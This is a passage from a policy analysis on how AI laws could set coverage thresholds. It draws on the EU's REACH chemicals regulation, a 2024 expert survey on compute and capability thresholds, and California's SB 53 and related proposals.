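REACH deals with premise 2 by separating the trigger for testing from the property being tested. A company knows how much of a chemical it plans to sell, so it can tell which tests it will need before anyone knows how toxic the chemical is. An AI law could use compute in the same way, requiring a short set of automated tests starting at 10^24 FLOP, agent tests at 10^25 and expert red-teaming at 10^26. The developer couldn't predict the results but could budget for the tests.

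The regulation also makes companies share data. Companies that register the same substance normally submit most of their information together. They may not repeat a test on vertebrate animals if the result already exists, and if they can't agree on how to divide the cost, they split it equally. Small companies complained about the price of access to existing data, so in 2016 the European Commission added rules requiring companies to itemise shared costs. Small companies also pay lower registration fees.

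Sharing tests works better for chemicals than for AI. A toxicity test of one company's chemical is valid for any other company that sells the same molecule, but language models with the same benchmark score may have different skills. The closest parallel in AI is a group of firms that adapt the same open-weight model. If 50 firms shared a $1 million evaluation of the original and each ran a $5,000 check on its own version, each would pay $25,000. Officials would still need to examine more closely any firm that had added dangerous training data.

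Tonnage has the same weakness as compute, because a small amount of a very toxic chemical can be more dangerous than a large amount of a mild one. Under separate powers in REACH, the EU can restrict a dangerous substance or require authorisation for its use even below one tonne. For AI, the equivalent would be a power to designate a dangerous model below the compute threshold.

Company-supplied data can also be poor. The European Chemicals Agency has repeatedly found gaps in the registrations it has checked. A law that makes developers test their own models would need similar checks, which would also need funding.

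### What experts favoured in 2024

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey on AI thresholds, asked experts about several of these choices. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and OECD.AI, invited 379 experts, and 166 responded. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, participants rated their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

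| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Developers should add safeguards when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 1.23 |
| The limits of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
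| Compute should identify models that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| There should be compute thresholds | 0.28 |

These answers broadly support staged testing, with compute as a filter and capability as the basis for safeguards. But support for the filter was lukewarm, and the most divisive statement was that some thresholds should use compute. Private-sector participants tended to oppose the filter, averaging −0.17, while everyone else averaged 0.79. The published percentages suggest that only about 25 participants said they worked in the private sector, so the gap's size is uncertain.

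Participants preferred checks before release (1.46), at regular intervals (1.41) and with each new version (1.30), and were close to neutral about checks before training (0.46). They preferred to have accredited third parties verify the results (1.28) rather than government bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). Following these preferences would improve the evidence but also raise the cost, because it would require repeated tests by outsiders.

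The survey is weak evidence about that trade-off. It listed seven possible challenges in setting and applying thresholds, and cost was not among them. It also defined a capability threshold as a combination of capabilities and adequate safeguards, so respondents who agreed with such thresholds didn't necessarily agree that capability should decide whom a law covers. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked directly whether thresholds were appropriate, and that their questions may have implied they were.

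In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, 26 said that compute thresholds should complement other types and not stand alone.

### California's review of its definitions

California will soon have to decide whether to include capability in SB 53, because the Department of Technology's yearly reviews start in 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust some definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

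*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, offers guidance on putting SB 53 into practice. It counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It generally advises using the law to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluations and ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents.

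Following this advice would mean changing the threshold in the definitions as evidence comes in. But SB 53 requires reports only from frontier developers, so it will produce little evidence about capable models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The department would need another source of evidence about those models, such as public tests of open-weight models.

Arnold and Bernardo favour legal limits on changes to the definition of covered models. For example, a clause could restrict later definitions to "the most advanced models to date in at least one domain" or to models that substantially increase a particular risk. They also want companies to get advance notice of changes, and want a competent body with access to data and experts to make them. The words "at least one domain" would allow California to include a specialised biological model, which SB 53 leaves out.

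Governor Newsom proposed much stronger rules on 18 November 2026, eight days after the Carnegie report. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), an expert group recommended independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, with the state setting baseline standards for "all AI companies". Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* instead describes independent oversight of every "major" AI company. The difference matters for premise 4 because the largest developers could afford to comply with testing at every stage, but the same requirement could put a university spin-off out of business. These were recommendations to the legislature, which was due to return on 7 December and could still limit their scope.

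California could also use capability to set its compute threshold. Each year, officials would test a sample of models, find the smallest amount of compute that had produced a particular dangerous capability, and set the next threshold somewhat below it. Developers could find out whether they were covered by checking a published number instead of testing their models, and public testers would do the expensive work.

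A compute threshold tied to a capability could fall quickly. Judging by DeepSeek-V3.2, a threshold tied to GPT-4's general ability would have fallen by a factor of five in less than three years, to an amount of compute that cost about $4 million at 2024 prices. Legislators would have to give companies enough notice to plan for such changes. They would also need a separate power to cover distilled models that reach the capability with far less compute than officials expected.
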